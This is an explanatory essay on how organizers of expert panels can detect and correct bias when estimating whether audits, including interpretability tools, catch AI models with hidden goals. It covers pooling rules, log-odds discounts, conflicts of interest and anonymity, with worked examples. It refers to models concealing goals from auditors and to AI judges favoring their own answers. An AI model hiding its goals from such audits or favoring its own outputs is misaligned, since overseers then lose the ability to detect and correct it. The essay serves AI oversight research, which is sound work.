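People who know more should sometimes give higher estimates. Li points out that well-informed grant reviewers can vouch for good work more confidently, so applications in their own area may do better even if they favor nobody. Similarly, if everyone on an audit panel starts at 0.40 and the published evidence is encouraging, a generalist who half understands it might honestly move to 0.45 and a specialist to 0.70. By Li's test for grants, a gap is more suspicious if specialists give the higher number even when the evidence is discouraging.

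Specialists may also have been optimists before they knew much about their field, like the graduate students in the earlier example. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that optimists' selection into the field shifts forecasts of human-level AI by decades.

Other fields have the same difficulty. In *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight*, Tichy examined large technology surveys in Germany and Austria and found that people who rated themselves as top experts tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributes this to their involvement in the technology and to underestimating practical obstacles. *From blur to blueprint* describes a panel that compared ways to take apart electric-car batteries and ranked laser methods highest. The organizers had tried to balance the panel but still could not rule out a bias toward lasers.

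The problem is much easier to solve when results arrive regularly. *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018) found widespread individual biases among analysts who forecast company earnings. These biases are easy to see and correct because companies publish their earnings. If an analyst's forecasts have been 5% too high for years, anyone can adjust for that. Nobody has such a record for audits of models with accidental hidden goals, so organizers need other ways to learn where a gap comes from.

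### Rating one's own tool and a rival's

Organizers can ask the inventors of two tools to estimate the detection probability for an audit with each tool. The inventors' answers need not count toward the panel's result.

| | Audit with tool X | Audit with tool Y |
|---|---|---|
| Inventor of X | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Inventor of Y | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The inventor of X rates X 0.30 higher than Y, and the inventor of Y rates X 0.10 lower than Y. These differences are 0.40 apart, so each inventor favors their own tool by 0.20 on average. Any real difference in quality between the tools cancels out when one difference is subtracted from the other.

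An inventor may know of strengths that nobody has published, so a single pair is weak evidence of bias. But inventors also know about unpublished failures, and over many pairs this knowledge should lower estimates at least as often as it raises them. If nearly every inventor favors their own tool, bias is the more likely explanation. More pairs also reduce the effect of chance. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the 0.20 estimate has a standard error of 0.1 for one pair and 0.03 for ten. Interpretability may be too small a field to supply ten pairs.

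Organizers could also compare the inventor's rating of X with that of someone equally skilled who had no part in developing it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes a similar comparison for language models that grade answers. Because a model may choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard, the paper counts as bias only the extra probability that a model favors its own wrong answer, compared with an equally capable model.

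The comparison misses any optimism that the inventors apply to both tools. If both inventors overrate every interpretability tool by 0.20, that bias cancels out along with the real difference in quality. Adding a behavioral test and its designer to the table would partly fix this.

### Giving everyone the same evidence

If specialists give higher estimates because they have read papers that generalists haven't, the gap should shrink once everyone has read the same papers. The organizers should choose those papers rather than leave the choice to each expert. In *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025), evaluators judged candidates from two groups, and their first impressions depended partly on how the groups compared. That comparison no longer predicted the final evaluations when the researchers gave evaluators information about the individual candidates, but the bias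 remained when evaluators could choose whether to get that information and how much. A long optional reading list would probably have the same weakness, so the organizers should require everyone to read one file that includes failed audits as well as successes.

The organizers should ask panelists for estimates before and after they read the file, and only then show them one another's estimates. In experiments with 369 evaluators, *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* found that people lowered their scores after seeing lower ones more readily than they raised them after seeing higher ones. If panelists saw the evidence and their colleagues' estimates together, the organizers couldn't tell which had changed their minds. A nuclear risk study that Montibeller and von Winterfeldt recommend as a model had experts discuss their approaches, but not their probabilities, before each gave an estimate.

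If the researchers' average then moves from 0.70 to 0.68 and the generalists' from 0.45 to 0.64, missing information probably explains most of the original gap, although some generalists may have deferred to the specialists who wrote the papers. If the averages barely move, something else explains the gap, but it may not be bias.

The debate between people worried about AI and skeptics, described earlier, is a good example. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the typical worried participant spent 31. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Misunderstanding explains little of the gap, because each side could summarize the other's arguments well.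 The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and trusted long theoretical arguments less, and honest people can disagree about such things even after reading everything.

### Checking promised updates and finding the disputed step

Experts can also state in advance which result would change their estimate. As described earlier, this helps opponents agree on a fair test, but it also lets organizers check whether people update as they promised. Suppose a proponent says that failure in an auditing game would lower their estimate from 0.70 to 0.50. The auditors fail, and the proponent now says 0.68 because the game was unfair. The complaint may be justified, but the proponent had approved the game, so the small update is better evidence of motivated reasoning than the original gap was. Skeptics who barely change their estimates after a success deserve the same suspicion.

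Each side should say which test results would change its mind. In the Forecasting Research Institute project, the worried group cared most about progress on alignment, while the skeptics cared most about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A result that changed one group's views would often not have changed the other's.

Conditional questions can show where two groups disagree. In this example, the interpretability researchers and the generalists each estimate three steps, assuming at each step that the earlier ones succeeded. The last two columns show different ways the generalists could arrive at 0.45.

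| Step | Researchers | Generalists, case A | Generalists, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden goal leaves a trace the tools can show | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| The auditors notice the trace | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| They identify the goal correctly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

In case A, the groups disagree only about whether hidden goals leave traces. Specialists should know most about this question, and experiments can partly test it. In case B, the researchers are more hopeful at every step, including those that depend heavily on the auditors' time and attention. This looks more like a general difference in optimism, though it doesn't show which group is wrong. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so that the combined numbers don't describe any coherent scenario. Organizers should therefore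 also ask experts for the overall probability directly.

The same researchers gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, after falsifying three of them and the reasons given for them. The expert objected to all three. An audit panel could similarly plant some figures that are too favorable to audits and others that are too unfavorable, then correct them immediately after the review. A proponent of audits who catches only the unfavorable errors is probably checking the evidence selectively.

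### A correction in log-odds

Organizers who have good evidence of a bias can try to subtract it. Subtracting a fixed amount from the probability itself can give impossible results, since taking 0.25 from an estimate of 0.20 leaves a negative number. Analysts avoid this by working in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability *p* is

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

A probability of 0.70 has log-odds of ln(0.70/0.30) = 0.85. Subtracting 0.5 leaves 0.35, or a probability of 0.59. Subtracting 1.0 leaves −0.15, or a probability of 0.46.

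| Reported probability | After subtracting 0.5 | After subtracting 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.14 |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

With the 10% prior used throughout, the undetected risk is 3.0% for the uncorrected estimate of 0.70, 4.1% after subtracting 0.5 from its log-odds, and 5.4% after subtracting 1.0. If the limit is 5%, subtracting more than 0.85 blocks the release. An organizer who picks 1.0 because it "seems about right" has therefore made the release decision alone, since the uncorrected estimate would have allowed it.

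The size of the subtraction therefore needs evidence, and the evidence from other fields conflicts. The average laboratory effect of wishful thinking, about 0.04 in probability, would justify subtracting roughly 0.2 in log-odds from a report of 0.70. The doctors who forecast their own trials overestimated the trials' chances of success by 0.66 in log-odds. The wind experts were too pessimistic, so a correction based on them would raise the estimate. None of these figures comes from interpretability researchers, and the doctors' error may have had little to do with their stakes in the trials.

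Evidence from the panel itself would be better. In the example with tools X and Y, the inventors' preference for their own tools is 0.83 in log-odds, and subtracting that would lower the 0.70 to 0.50. But that figure comes from one pair of people and would apply only to inventors. A panel that lowers proponents' estimates should also be willing to raise those of skeptics who show the opposite bias.

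A fixed discount also changes what experts report. Suppose the organizers announce that they will subtract 0.5 from the log-odds of any estimate given by an expert with a conflict of interest. An expert who believes 0.59 can report 0.70 and end up at 0.59 after the correction, while an honest expert with the same belief ends up at 0.46. If the organizers notice the inflation and raise the discount to 1.0, the strategic expert can report 0.79 to offset it. *EXPLICIT* lists this behavior as a risk of expert elicitation, because the people who know a topic best may shape their answers to influence the outcome, whatever they believe.

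It seems wiser to publish the uncorrected estimates as the main result, and show how several discounts for experts' interests would change them, than to keep the discount secret, because experts would only try to guess it. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which proposes standard methods for health agencies, accepts adjustments that make an expert's answers coherent and consistent, but not those meant to reduce the variation between experts.

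### How the pooling rule changes the answer

Suppose the illustrative panel of twelve gives these best guesses.

| Group | Estimates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Auditors and builders of test models | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Specialists in other detection methods | 0.35, 0.20, 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Generalists | 0.55, 0.50, 0.30 | 0.45 |

The next table combines them in several ways.

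| Rule | Detection probability | Undetected risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all twelve | 0.49 | 5.1% |
| Median | 0.55 | 4.5% |
| Trimmed mean, without the two highest and two lowest | 0.51 | 4.9% |
| Group-weighted mean, with half weight for interpretability researchers | 0.46 | 5.4% |
| Group-weighted mean, with double weight for interpretability researchers and auditors | 0.54 | 4.6% |

The model passes a 5% limit under three of these rules and fails under two, so organizers should choose the rule before they see any estimates. The mean suits this calculation best if each expert is equally likely to be right, because the undetected risk rises in proportion to 1 − *d*. The median ignores how extreme the outlying estimates are. Here it would be the same whether the lowest estimate were 0.05 or 0.35, though these imply risks of 9.5% and 6.5% respectively.

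A median or trimmed mean is safer when an extreme answer may be a mistake, but trimming automatically would discard the answer of a lone skeptic who is right. The expert's written reasons will often show whether an extreme answer is a mistake, as they might for the cyber expert who apparently overlooked the baseline. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, the study that expert took part in, checked whether experts whose answers were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as people who know they are in the minority perhaps should. An outlier who answers 0.05 with a range of 0.04 to 0.06 deserves a follow-up question.

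The number of people in each group matters as much as the rule. If the group averages stay the same but interpretability researchers have six of the twelve seats and each other group has two, the mean rises to 0.56 and the undetected risk falls to 4.4%. If specialists in other detection methods have the six seats instead, the mean is 0.39 and the risk is 6.1%. An organizer could move the result by 1.7 percentage points by choosing which of these groups gets six seats.

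Fixing each group's weight in advance prevents this, because a group of six then counts no more than a group of two. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends equal weights for experts by default but allows other weights when the experts come from different disciplines and disagree a lot. An audit panel meets both conditions. Performance weights are another option, but the case for them is strongest in fields with better seed questions.

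### Carrying the disagreement through to the risk

The mean risk is 5.1%, but the evaluators disagree widely. Their twelve estimates imply risks from 2% to 9.5%, and the group averages imply 3% to 8%. Four evaluators think the model exceeds the 5% limit, seven think it is below, and one puts it right at the limit.

Each evaluator is also unsure of their estimate. If every evaluator's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.15, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of about 0.26, or 2.6 percentage points of undetected risk. About two-thirds of the variance comes from disagreement between evaluators, so narrower individual ranges wouldn't reduce the combined uncertainty much.

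Organizers can combine the two kinds of uncertainty in a simulation that repeatedly draws random values from the experts' ranges. Murray and colleagues' method takes all the numbers in each draw from the same expert, which matters if the panel also estimates *m*, the prior probability that the model is misaligned. Suppose one expert says *m* = 5% and *d* = 0.8, and another says *m* = 15% and *d* = 0.2. Their estimates imply undetected risks of 1% and 12%, which average 6.5%. Averaging *m* and *d* separately gives 10% × 0.5 = 5%, which is too low because the expert who is more worried about misalignment also trusts audits less.

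### What to publish

Readers can't judge how much the choice of experts affected the result unless the organizers publish:

- the estimates and ranges by group, with the number of people in each
- the evaluators' declared interests
- the number of refusals in each group, with the reasons
- each evaluator's written reasons
- the result with and without experts who have conflicts of interest
- the range of results across all reasonable choices of rule, weights and exclusions

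Reporting results by group avoids presenting an average that matches nobody's view. In the AI risk debate, the midpoint between the two groups' medians was about 10%, which represented neither the worried participants nor the skeptics.

Published elicitations often omit the experts' interests. *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment* reviewed studies in which clinicians estimated how long patients would live after a treatment. None of the studies from the general literature included conflict declarations. Two assessments for NICE, which advises England's health service on treatments, mentioned collecting declarations, but the public documents didn't include them.

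The result without conflicted experts depends on which interests count as conflicts. The strictest rules would keep people with serious conflicts from giving estimates, but exceptions and smaller interests would remain. Suppose the two researchers who said 0.80 and 0.70 have small grants from AI developers, and the specialist who said 0.05 runs a competing research program. Leaving out the two researchers raises the undetected risk from 5.1% to 5.7%, but leaving out all three raises it only to 5.2%. An organizer who left out only the experts with financial interests would conclude that conflicts had made the panel too optimistic, even though the effects of the financial and research interests largely canceled out.

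Across all these rules, seat allocations and exclusions, the undetected risk ranges from 4.4% to 6.1%. Subtracting 0.5 or 1.0 from the interpretability researchers' log-odds gives 5.4% or 5.7%, within the same range. The panel therefore can't settle whether the model meets a 5% limit, and the organizers should say so. The choice of version wouldn't matter if the limit were 7%, which the average meets in every version, or 3%, which it meets in none. The organizers should list the versions before they see the estimates, so that they can't drop the inconvenient ones. They should also publish the range of individual estimates, 2% to 9.5%, because the average can vary little between versions even when the experts disagree widely.

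### Anonymity

An employee who thinks the employer's audits are weak may say so only if nobody outside the panel will know. Hiding names within the panel can also reduce the tendency to anchor on a colleague's number, as Montibeller and von Winterfeldt note. But readers who don't know who gave an estimate can't adjust for that person's interests.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 272 experts, shows this trade-off. Many of the panelists are named as co-authors or in the acknowledgments, but the researchers collected their answers anonymously. In the declaration of interests, the researchers acknowledge that some panelists may work for organizations with commercial or policy interests in AI. They argue that anonymity and aggregate reporting limit the influence of those interests on the results. These measures may reduce pressure from employers and colleagues,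 but they don't stop a shareholder from giving a biased estimate.

Publishing forecasts under aliases is a reasonable compromise. Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, the public data from the AI risk debate, lists each participant's forecasts under an alias and labels the person as worried or skeptical. An audit panel could use aliases with broad labels such as "has a financial interest" or "has published doubts about audits".

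In a small field, even broad labels can identify people. Dividing twelve evaluators into four groups, and each group into those with and without a financial interest, makes eight categories averaging 1.5 people each. The written reasons may also mention an experiment that only one person ran. Averages can reveal individual answers too. If the specialist who said 0.05 were the only person with a conflict, the published averages would be 0.49 with that person and 0.53 without, and a reader could recover the specialist's answer by calculating 12 × 0.49 − 11 × 0.53 = 0.05.

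Different readers can therefore see different amounts of detail, and Jackson and colleagues recommend such tiered disclosure for AI risk models in general. The public could see estimates under aliases, with labels that each cover at least three people, and reasons that the organizers have paraphrased and the experts have approved. A few outside reviewers, bound to secrecy and with no ties to the developer, could see the names and full declarations and rerun the analysis without anyone they consider conflicted. They could then publish how much the result changed, rounded enough to protect the experts they removed.
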